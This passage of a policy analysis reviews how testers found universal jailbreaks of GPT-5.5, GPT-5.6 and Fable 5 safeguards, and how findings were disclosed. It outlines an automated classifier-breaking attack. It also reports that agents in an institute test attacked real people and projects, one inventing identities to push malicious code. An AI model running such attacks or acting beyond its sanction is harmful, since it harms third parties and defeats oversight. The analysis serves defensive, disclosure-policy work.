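Finally, the retest has to cover the configuration that customers will use. This is harder now that developers use classifiers that read the main model's internal signals. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model and runs them on Sol and Terra but not on Luna, so finding no weaknesses on Sol is little evidence that Luna has none. Several of Anthropic's outside testers worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards like those of Fable 5. Their results are informative, but they come from a different product than Fable 5.

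The shipped configuration also keeps changing. Both companies have said they will keep reducing the number of harmless requests they block, which helps users but can reopen a gap. A retest applies only to the version and date it covers, and the easiest protection is to rerun every known attack after each change.

### GPT-5.5: a fix that the testers could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the British institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in multi-step agent tasks. It took six hours of expert work to develop.

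OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave the institute a version to test. Because of a configuration problem in that version, the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked, and the model went on sale without that verification.

OpenAI also says the launch configuration blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from a separate set of campaigns by outside testers. But that result covers the attacks found in those campaigns, and OpenAI does not mention the institute's jailbreak when reporting it. OpenAI probably ran its own test of the institute's attack on the final version, since it had good reason to, but it does not report a result.

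The mistake is easy to make when a company is changing safeguards days before a launch. Testers can catch it early by agreeing on a short list of requests that the new safeguards should definitely block, and sending those first. If one gets through, the testers know the configuration is wrong before they spend a day attacking it.

### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

OpenAI used far more automated testing for GPT-5.6, which followed in July. Its search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI then measured the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software.

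With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks before OpenAI's repairs and none after them. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, and if OpenAI ran all of them, a result of zero implies a true success rate below about 0.2% for that attack.

This retest of a known attack is well designed because it uses long tasks and checks whether the jailbreak makes the model less capable. It provides no evidence about attacks that OpenAI's search did not find.

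The British testers reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round up to publication of the system card, the testers found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, including some that let an agent complete long tasks that involved finding flaws and developing exploits. They often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber work.

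As in 2025, OpenAI gave the government testers access that an ordinary attacker lacks, including the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Four private testing organisations had much the same access for more than a month, starting on 3 June.

OpenAI says it mitigated all the private testers' findings before launch, but for the institute's findings it says that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported". That wording leaves open whether every mitigation succeeded. It also covers only the jailbreaks reported, and the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

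That forecast fits OpenAI's measurements. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Real traffic contains far fewer hard cases, but a determined attacker produces them on purpose.

OpenAI promised the AI Security Institute further testing of GPT-5.6. As of 26 October 2026, the institute's blog lists no post about a retest of either model's safeguards. The testers may have done one privately, as they did most of the 2025 work.

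### Fable 5: what "universal" leaves out

The institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic provided. Within hours, the testers built a jailbreak that worked for single questions about both finding and exploiting flaws. Over about two more days they extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes allowed several harmful steps in a row but could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. The institute said in a statement to Anthropic that it was already modifying the attack in ways that might succeed. Anthropic released the model while that work was going on.

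Three days after the release, Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The institute's attack did not meet that definition because, although it worked on more than one kind of offensive request, it could not sustain a long task.

OpenAI's first requirement is less strict. It asks its private testers for an attack that produces prohibited output on several examples, and only then tries the attack on long tasks. The institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 might well have met that initial standard for a universal jailbreak. A reader who compares "universal jailbreaks in every round" for GPT-5.6 with "no universal jailbreak" for Fable 5 will therefore overestimate the difference. There is still a difference, because the attacks on GPT-5.6 completed long tasks and the one on Fable 5, at that stage, did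 not.

Anthropic had also written down that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. According to the interim results, they did so for complete long tasks but not for single questions.

On 30 June, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and said that experts were still looking. It built the new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report, and its description of the fix does not mention the British jailbreak. The fix might also stop that jailbreak, but nobody has published a test of this.

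### GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1

The models that followed in September have better published results, all from their developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has therefore fallen from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, compared with more than 99% for Sol.

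Fewer attacks succeed when a classifier backs up a model's refusals. If a monitor that misses 19.4% of cases, like the one for GPT-5.6 on its hardest cyber examples, checked whatever Sol's refusals let through, about 8% of attempts would get past both layers. With Astra's refusals, about 1.6% would. These figures are only illustrative because they combine results from different test sets. They also assume that the layers fail independently, but an attacker designs a universal jailbreak to beat both together. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

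OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol over longer tasks, citing its offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks and repairs. In late September the British institute published an evaluation of Astra, but it covered the model's tendency to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the company's draft severity scale, so if Anthropic means it in that sense, the statement doesn't rule out high-severity jailbreaks. The claim is in one way weaker than "no universal jailbreak", but it is arguably more useful because it refers to what an attacker would gain.

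### Hours as a measure of strength

Several of these accounts measure a safeguard by how long experts took to break it. The measure is easy to understand, and the time an attack takes is a real burden on the attacker. The AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of evaluations. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* that, over six months of that period, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although the institute's testers eventually broke every system they attacked.

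| Target | Time | What the testers had achieved by then |
|---|---|---|
| Some models, six months apart | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | A jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Answers to all the malicious cyber queries supplied, including in agent tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | Often "within hours" | Universal jailbreaks, some good enough for long agent tasks |
| Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
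| Fable 5 | About two more days | Several harmful steps in a row, some of the time |

The result that testers had to reach differs from row to row, and so does the access they had. An automated search can run overnight without adding to the count of expert hours. Testers also improve. OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers carry knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, so a safeguard of constant strength would seem to get weaker each year. The reverse happened with Fable 5, where the institute had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. It warned that the time and effort it spent there did not measure the safeguards' relative strength and were not directly comparable with its tests of other models.

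The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on luck. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one search that ended after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time anywhere between about 1.6 and 240 hours. A single figure like the one for GPT-5.5 is therefore a very weak guide to how long the next team would need.

This objection matters less for large changes. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a factor of 42. If each figure came from one search and the models were equally hard to break, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about once in 43 comparisons, so the improvement was probably real. A gap between six hours and seven could easily be due to chance.

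The number of hours it takes to break a safeguard is most useful when one team attacks successive versions of the same system with the same access and definition of success. Two or three teams working separately would help even more, because the differences between their times would show how much luck was involved. The published figure should come with the number of people, the computing power they used and the number of flags they set off.

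### Releasing with known weaknesses, or waiting

None of the three 2026 releases waited for a clean result from the institute, which has no power to demand one. There are decent arguments for not waiting. The institute's testers have broken the safeguards of every system they have attacked, so requiring a clean result would probably prevent any release. Developers can also learn things from public attacks and signs of misuse in live traffic that they cannot learn from a short test.

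OpenAI also argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 helps defenders now, because it believes the model is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks. It says this advantage may shrink as models improve. The argument is plausible, but it only supports releasing the model's defensive skills, and the institute's jailbreaks unlocked work on exploits, which OpenAI meant to reserve for vetted users.

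The case for waiting is that a developer can withdraw a model after launch, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but cannot take back an exploit that someone has already obtained. Postponing the launch by a week, by contrast, loses a week's revenue. Waiting also removes a conflict of interest, because a retest that must finish before an announced launch date tends to end on time even if it is incomplete. The institute described its work on Fable 5 as coming from a "compressed testing window".

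The value of delaying a release depends on what the extra time is for. With GPT-5.5, the institute already had a working attack and needed only a correctly configured system to try it on. The test would probably have taken a few days at most and the result could have changed the decision, so it is hard to see why the release could not wait.

Each round of testing GPT-5.6 had produced new jailbreaks, and one more round would probably have produced another. Waiting for a round that found none could have taken months. A better test for release is whether jailbreaks take attackers more effort with each round. The institute said that jailbreaks often took only hours, which suggests that the effort required had not risen much, though the card gives no figures for individual rounds.

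Developers can also reduce the harm a failure causes, as Anthropic did with the wide safety margin on Fable 5. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for its earlier models, and the company intends to relax them as it learns. Starting cautiously makes sense if nobody can verify the fix in time, as long as someone retests the safeguards after each relaxation.

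OpenAI says that in August 2026 it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. That decision concerned the security of its own development work. No developer has yet announced delaying a public release because a government tester's retest failed or could not take place.

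## Deciding when to publish and what to withhold

On 30 April 2026, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the British institute announced that it had jailbroken the model. The date comes from the vulnerability disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The institute still could not confirm that OpenAI's repairs worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). Someone who finds a software flaw would normally wait for a working patch or a deadline before publishing.

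### The finder's options

Suppose a tester finds a single passage of text that makes an online bookshop's assistant reveal the ending of any novel. The tester could wait to publish the passage until the shop has repaired the assistant, so that readers don't learn an attack that still works. But a repair that stops the passage 99 times in 100 may satisfy the shop and not the tester, and they could disagree for months about whether to publish.

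A fixed period sets the publication date in advance. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days and argues that a shorter limit would not speed up repairs, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that keeping an unfixed flaw quiet doesn't work well, because other people often publish such flaws first. CERT/CC does not promise to publish every report. It gives more time for repairs that change a standard, and the same extension would suit a safeguard that needs a new architecture.

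The tester could also describe the kind of weakness without publishing the passage, for instance by saying that certain text placed before a question makes the assistant ignore its rules. Other bookshops would know what to test for, and customers would know that the shop's protection had failed. But outsiders could not check the claim, and a skilled attacker would get a hint about where to look, though the hint would help little if attackers already knew the general approach.

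Testers are sometimes justified in telling only the developer and the government what they find. If a jailbreak draws out instructions for a weapon, few members of the public could do anything useful with a warning. Officials could still alert the people who need to prepare, as CERT/CC does when it gives early notice to critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. But if nobody publishes anything, outsiders cannot judge whether the testing is worth its cost.

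A government tester could even tell the developer nothing, either because an intelligence agency might want to use the weakness or because the jailbreak already circulates online, leaving little to report. Neither reason is strong for a new universal jailbreak of a product that millions of people use, because a criminal may be the next to find it.

### The attack published in February 2026

The institute combined several of these options early in 2026, after its testers built an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. It described the work in a post, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, and a longer paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). The institute disclosed these findings itself, whereas in September 2025 the companies had told the public what the government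 testers found.

The institute told both companies at least six weeks before it published. Both reproduced the attack with the institute's help and developed countermeasures specific to it. They were still testing these countermeasures with the institute when the post appeared. Both confirmed that they knew of no earlier attack of this kind that had beaten their classifiers. Anthropic agreed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, so there was no public argument about severity like the one over Fable 5.

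The six-week minimum is three days short of CERT/CC's 45-day limit, but the actual interval may have been longer. The institute does not say whether it set the publication date at the start or whether the companies could have postponed it. It also has not published any measurement of how well the countermeasures work.

The institute held back the attack texts, the code and some details of the algorithm. It then watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that they would need substantial further research to succeed against a real system. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company had needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. That much expert work would deter a casual attacker but only delay a well-funded one. Testing the censored version on outsiders is a good idea, because people who know a secret are bad at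 judging how much they have revealed. But the institute does not report how many engineers tried or how long they had.

The case for publishing is less clear when no simple patch exists. The institute argues that the attack exploits something fundamental about classifiers rather than a one-off flaw that a developer can patch. That is a sound argument against withholding the paper until there is a fix, which might never come. But it also means that what the paper teaches attackers will stay useful for longer than a description of a patched software flaw would.

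The institute's weakest argument is that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar approaches already, because the central idea is a natural one. The institute spent months developing the attack, and neither company had seen one like it succeed, which suggests that the idea was less obvious beforehand than it looks now. But attackers don't announce their methods, so the companies' experience is only partial evidence.

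The best argument for publishing is that it helps companies defend their systems. The institute found that checking one exchange at a time is unlikely to stop the attack, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Any company that relies on classifiers can use this advice, and the institute could hardly have told all of them in confidence. Developing the attack also triggers a very large number of blocks. The institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, but an ordinary account would probably be closed long before the attack succeeded. Publishing the advice while withholding the attack's working details was probably the right decision, although its safety depends on developers closing accounts that trigger so many blocks.

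### How long the public waited

The table measures the known cases from the developer's first knowledge of a weakness to the first public mention of it.

| Weakness | When the developer knew | First public mention | Interval | State of the fix at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent exploit chain | Between 17 and 31 July 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 43 to 57 days | Fixed within one business day of the report |
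| Universal attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards | May 2025 at the earliest | 17 July 2025, in a system card | Up to 77 days | Patched, but the testers had not checked the final repairs |
| Automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers | At least six weeks before publication | February 2026 | At least 42 days | Countermeasures developed, work continuing |
| GPT-5.5 universal jailbreak | Before the April 2026 release | 30 April 2026 at the latest | At least about a week | Several changes made, final version unverified |

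The ChatGPT Agent dates assume that CAISI reported the flaws in July, the month it tested the released product. OpenAI says the collaboration took place that month but gives no date for the report. If CAISI reported the flaws before 29 July, the public waited longer than CERT/CC's 45 days. Publication came well within Project Zero's 90 days whichever day in July CAISI reported them.

However, the 90-day limit applies to vendors that have not fixed the flaw, and OpenAI had fixed it. Under Project Zero's rule for patched flaws, the technical details would have come out between 17 and 31 August. OpenAI's post came 12 to 26 days later and contained no technical details. Users did not have to install the fix, so OpenAI could safely have announced the finding in general terms in July. It probably waited so that it could publish together with Anthropic, whose account appeared the same day.

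The institute's GPT-5.5 disclosure was very fast by the standards of CERT/CC and Project Zero, but it also revealed less. Their deadlines are for a full advisory that lets other engineers understand the flaw, while the institute disclosed that an attack existed, how broad it was and how long it took to build. Releasing this limited information early seems reasonable even without a verified fix. Buyers learn that the safeguard can fail, and attackers gain little because they would have tried to break a new model anyway.

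These publication dates follow launches, company announcements and a research paper, and none appears to depend on when the weakness was reported. The simplest improvement would be to publish the date the developer received each report. Project Zero already does this before a fix exists, and the date alone doesn't help an attacker. Without it, outsiders can only estimate how quickly a developer responded, which is why the table gives ranges.

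### Weaknesses that several developers share

The February attack worked against two companies' classifiers, and the institute told both. Its account of the disclosure mentions only the companies whose systems it tested, so other developers with similar classifiers may not have learned of the attack until it was published. CERT/CC would probably have told more people. It generally gives early information to anyone it trusts who can help solve the problem, often including vendors whose products do not have the flaw.

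*Policy Pulse* argues that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". It estimates that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak affected hundreds of millions of people who use products built on the model, and says existing reporting systems were not designed for a flaw on that scale. It does not show how it reached that estimate, and it mixes up two kinds of exposure. People who use those products do not have to install anything, because OpenAI can repair the safeguards for all of them at once. The newsletter also offers no evidence that the jailbreak works on another company's model. If it did, coordination would matter a great deal, because OpenAI's repair would not fix the other company's model.

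Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share repairs, for example by holding data that they could all use to train their classifiers. A first step is FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers from six American universities, which sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

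The slowest developer is a problem for any shared embargo. If everyone waits for that company, customers of the others stay uninformed needlessly. If the finder publishes the method when most developers are ready, the slow company's model becomes the obvious target. Naming the companies that have not fixed the weakness would put pressure on them but also help attackers find vulnerable models. One compromise would be to describe the class of weakness on a fixed date, without naming the remaining developers, and to name them later if they still do nothing.

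Developers of hosted models can fix a weakness more discreetly than software vendors can. The Meltdown embargo ended early partly because outsiders noticed unusual patches in public code. A company that retrains a classifier on its own servers publishes nothing that outsiders can compare with the old version. Several companies could therefore finish their repairs weeks apart with less risk of revealing the weakness. Anyone using the jailbreak would notice that it had stopped working on one model, but they already know the method.

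Nobody could keep AI agents' general vulnerability to hijacking secret, and NIST openly describes how such attacks work. But CAISI keeps its own hijacking test set private to stop developers from training their models to pass it and attackers from copying it.

### Open-weight models

An embargo gives developers time to fix a weakness, but no fix can reach the copies of an open-weight model that have already been released. People who run those copies have to add their own protections, and they are more likely to do so if early publication alerts them that the built-in safeguards are weak.

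Ordinary disclosure can still work before the developer releases the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A weakness reported and fixed in those two weeks would be fixed in every copy, while a fix made after release would not reach copies already downloaded.

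CAISI has had to decide how to publish findings about open-weight models more often than about any other kind. It released five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

| Models | Published | What the public learned about safeguards and hijacking |
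|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Much weaker than US models against jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot | After tests in November 2025 | Little; mainly capability, censorship and adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Nothing; capability and cost only |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 17 July 2026, a month after release | Mixed results on cyber and biological requests and on hijacking |
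| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | 23 July 2026, a week after release | The model's safeguards did not stop it attempting cyber-attacks in the tests |

In June the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, but the two July reports still appeared. Either the ban had eased or it did not cover Chinese models. The second explanation is more likely, because members of Congress were still asking in August why the centre no longer published its safety reports.

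### Whether the Chinese developers had notice

CAISI probably did not warn the developers. Its announcement on DeepSeek and its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mention no warning, although it may have contacted them privately. CAISI also did not need the companies' help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It tested the DeepSeek models in the same way, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

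The DeepSeek announcement also had a political purpose. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". The political purpose does not make the measurements wrong, but it makes a courtesy warning to DeepSeek less likely.

The lack of notice did little harm for most of the jailbreak results. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek could have tried the same jailbreak itself. For GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards, CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Publishing a success rate for a public method reveals no new attack, so CAISI had nothing to keep secret while the developer worked on a fix.

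Public knowledge of a weakness has not always led developers to fix it either. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak developed for DeepSeek's previous model still worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

Notice would have been more useful for the hijacking results. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, none of which succeeded, and also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US models. Z.ai did not have the new attacks, and it announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published. If CAISI had shared the attacks privately, Z.ai could have trained the new model to resist them. American officials might not want to help a Chinese competitor, but many of those who would benefit are companies outside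 China that build products on Z.ai's models.

A draft would also have let the developers comment. CAISI tested the Chinese models without classifiers and the closed US models with the protections that ordinary customers get. That is the right comparison for someone who runs their own copy of a Chinese model, but CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' own services might give different results. CERT/CC invites vendors to comment and publishes their comments even if it disagrees. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 quotes Z.ai's published claims about the model's abilities and responds to them, but it contains no reply from Z.ai on safeguards.

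### The cost of holding results back

The former official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The evaluation that CAISI published that September covered R1 and two later models. By then, downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The delay left the people downloading the models without a warning, and it gave DeepSeek no useful time to make fixes before publication, since nobody has said that the company knew of the results. The former official is the only source for the delay, but was in a position to see it.

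The Kimi K3 assessment came out much faster. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so companies could read about the weak safeguards before they could download the weights. The institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted, and they labelled the results preliminary.

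Four days would have given Moonshot very little time to strengthen the safeguards, and TechInformed reports that the company has since released the weights. An earlier private report might have helped if Moonshot had been willing to act on it. Attackers could learn from the publication that K3 would attempt offensive work, but anyone with an account could have found that out by asking the model, so keeping such an easily found weakness secret would have protected nobody.

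Britain's AI Security Institute sees another use for publishing about open-weight models. In its July 2026 analysis of how far they trail the best closed models, it treats the gap as time in which defenders with access to closed systems can act before the same abilities become available with weaker safeguards. Those defenders need to know how large the gap is and how little the safeguards will do once it closes, but they do not need the text of a jailbreak.

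The value of keeping a method secret depends on who controls the copy of the model. Someone running a downloaded model can remove its refusals anyway, so hiding a new jailbreak from them achieves little. Secrecy is more useful against hijacking, because the attacker does not control the copy and the victim is usually its owner. A new hijacking method for a popular open-weight model would stay dangerous for as long as people used that version. A tester who finds one should tell the developer and the large companies that host the model, publicly describe the type of attack so that others can add protection, and keep the working attack text private for years.

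## What the public learned in each case

The public can usually look up how a vendor handled a software flaw, but the record has large gaps for the safeguard weaknesses that government testers have found. The table compares ten cases since 2024. It includes the Fable 5 bypass, which Amazon's researchers found, because the US government acted on it. A dash means that no known public source gives the information.

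| Weakness | Finder | Developer told | Fixed | Public | First to publish | Independent check of the fix | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attacks on four unnamed models | UK AISI | By 20 May 2024 | — | 20 May 2024 | UK AISI | — | Names of models and developers |
| ChatGPT Agent exploit chain | CAISI | Probably July 2025 | Within one business day | 12 September 2025 | OpenAI | — | Day of the report; what OpenAI changed |
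| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | In stages, May to August 2025 | Seven attacks by 17 July 2025; the rest — | 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Not before the July launch; testing went on afterwards | Dates and contents of single reports |
| Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | — | — | 12 September 2025 | Anthropic | Testers received later versions; result — | Number of weaknesses, success rates |
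| Automated attack on two companies' classifiers | UK AISI | At least six weeks before publication | — | 17 February 2026 | UK AISI | Under way; result — | Attack texts, code, parts of the method |
| GPT-5.5 universal jailbreak | UK AISI | Before the April 2026 release | — | 30 April 2026 at the latest | Probably OpenAI | Tried, but a configuration problem prevented it | Whether the final version stops the attack |
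| Fable 5, single questions and short agent tasks | UK AISI | By 9 June 2026 | — | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | — | Whether the later classifier stops it |
| Fable 5 bypass | Amazon | — | By 1 July 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | By CAISI, according to Anthropic | Amazon's report; the government's directive |
| GPT-5.6 universal jailbreaks | UK AISI | Over several rounds before release | — | July 2026 | OpenAI | — | Number of jailbreaks; effort in each round |
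| Kimi K3's weak cyber safeguards | UK AISI and CAISI | — | — | 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | — | Whether the developer had any warning |

No row gives the exact day the developer learned of the weakness. Only two rows give a usable time for a complete fix, and one of those, OpenAI's one business day, is counted from an unknown date. Developers published first in six cases and probably in a seventh. The public has two outside opinions on finished repairs, the British institute's on OpenAI's biological safeguards and CAISI's on Fable 5, and the developer relayed each one.

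The table can't include findings that stayed private. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes one large set. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. They found 139 new ways past safeguards. When the article appeared, NIST had not published the results, reportedly for political reasons.

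### From colours to names

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), UK AISI's first public results, covered five models already in public use. It did not name the models or their developers, and called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Testers asked four of them harmful questions from a public benchmark and a private set, first plainly and then with one fairly basic attack per model. Without an attack, the Green model complied with up to 28% of the private questions. Under attack, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

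Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) reports those compliance rates as 90% to 100%. Counting the best of five attempts raises such rates. If attempts were independent, a model that complied 37% of the time would comply at least once in five attempts about 90% of the time. That is still a poor result, because an attacker can also try five times.

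An outsider could run the public benchmark on any model and check whether the overall results held. But the public could not tell which product Green was or whether its developer later fixed it. The institute said it had given each developer detailed findings on its own model. Anonymity was defensible for a first attempt, because all four models did badly and the testers had tuned a separate attack for each, so a ranking by name would have meant little. The institute also published quickly. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates the tests to April, mentions an earlier test of an unreleased model, and promises more about such work "in due course".

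Later in 2024 the institute and its American counterpart did name two models they had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. An undated Raconteur article reports that the institute found several ways to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It contrasts the two evaluations with 22 models that the institute had tested anonymously, where 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one success in every 29 attempts.

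The developers' posts of September 2025 named the companies and described the kind of repair that followed, but gave few numbers. Outsiders can test some of the claims. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account could try to disprove Anthropic's claim that its systems could now recognise harmful requests however they were disguised, at the risk of losing the account. Nobody outside OpenAI can test its claim that it fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day.

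In 2026 UK AISI named companies in several of its own accounts of safeguard weaknesses. Its February post reported that its automated attack had beaten Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's after about 800,000, which gives other companies an idea of how much suspicious traffic to look for. The account of the GPT-5.5 finding includes the product's name and a measure of effort, but no evidence about the repair. The Kimi K3 result is the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run similar tests, whether or not its developer cooperated with the institutes.

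The move from identifying models by colour to naming them is also incomplete. As of 26 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog had posts titled as evaluations of Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, but no post title mentioned the safeguards of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The public knows about the jailbreaks of those two models from the developers' system cards. Davies, whose team at the institute finds such weaknesses, said it was "pretty hard to track what's happening with jailbreaking" from the outside, because system cards, academic papers and social media suggest different things.

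### What a software advisory contains

In March 2022, anyone running Linux could look up CVE-2022-0847, the catalogue number for Dirty Pipe, compare their version with the corrected ones and decide whether to update. Kellermann's account also gave the date he told each group of developers. OpenAI's September 2025 post gives no CVE number, even for the two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Companies often repair software on their own servers without issuing an advisory, so this omission is not unusually secretive.

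An identifier makes clear which weakness people are discussing. By mid-June 2026, Fable 5 had at least two known problems, the British institute's jailbreak and Amazon's bypass, and Anthropic responded to both by saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If each had been numbered, readers could easily have asked which of them the new classifier fixed.

Affected versions are harder to specify for AI systems. The name "GPT-5.5" identifies a model, but OpenAI changed the safeguards around it several times before launch and can change them again without renaming the product. A disclosure could give a range of dates instead. Someone who used ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 while logged in to a shop or an email account could then check whether any strange activity there fell within those dates. OpenAI did not publish the date it fixed the weakness, and its post does not say whether it looked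 for earlier use of the attack.

### A dated account of the institute's own incident

The British institute published a dated account in August 2026, after one of its own tests went wrong. Its staff had run a simulated network attack 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

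| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The evaluation starts, and so does the unsanctioned activity |
| 28 July | Security monitoring flags unusual data transfers; staff stop the runs and isolate the machines within about an hour |
| 3 August | The institute tells OpenAI |
| 4 August | The institute and OpenAI both publish |

OpenAI (2026) gives the date on which OpenAI heard, and it agrees with the institute's account on the day of detection and on the two actions by OpenAI's model. Readers can therefore compare two accounts, which they cannot do for most of the weaknesses in the first table. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* confirms the publication date and includes a statement from Anthropic, but does not give the day Anthropic heard.

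The institute also listed its own mistakes. It had misconfigured the task in some runs, had no system designed to monitor the test live, and had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place. It also planned an outside review by the testing organisation METR. Further posts followed on 1 and 23 October.

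This account was easier to write than one about a jailbreak because the institute was describing its own conduct, people outside the institute had already seen part of it on GitHub, and there was no unrepaired safeguard for readers to attack. Still, the institute published within a week of discovering the problem, before finishing its investigation, and stated what it did not yet know. The February post on the automated attack could have included the date each company received the report without revealing more about the method.

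### The reasons for silence

The risk of misuse is the best reason to withhold details such as the attack texts and code that the British institute held back in February. The Trump administration seems to have applied this argument much more widely in June, when it stopped CAISI's reports. If Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns* is right, officials argued that some findings could expose sensitive information about frontier systems. They were apparently less worried about Chinese companies' systems, since CAISI still published reports on those in July.

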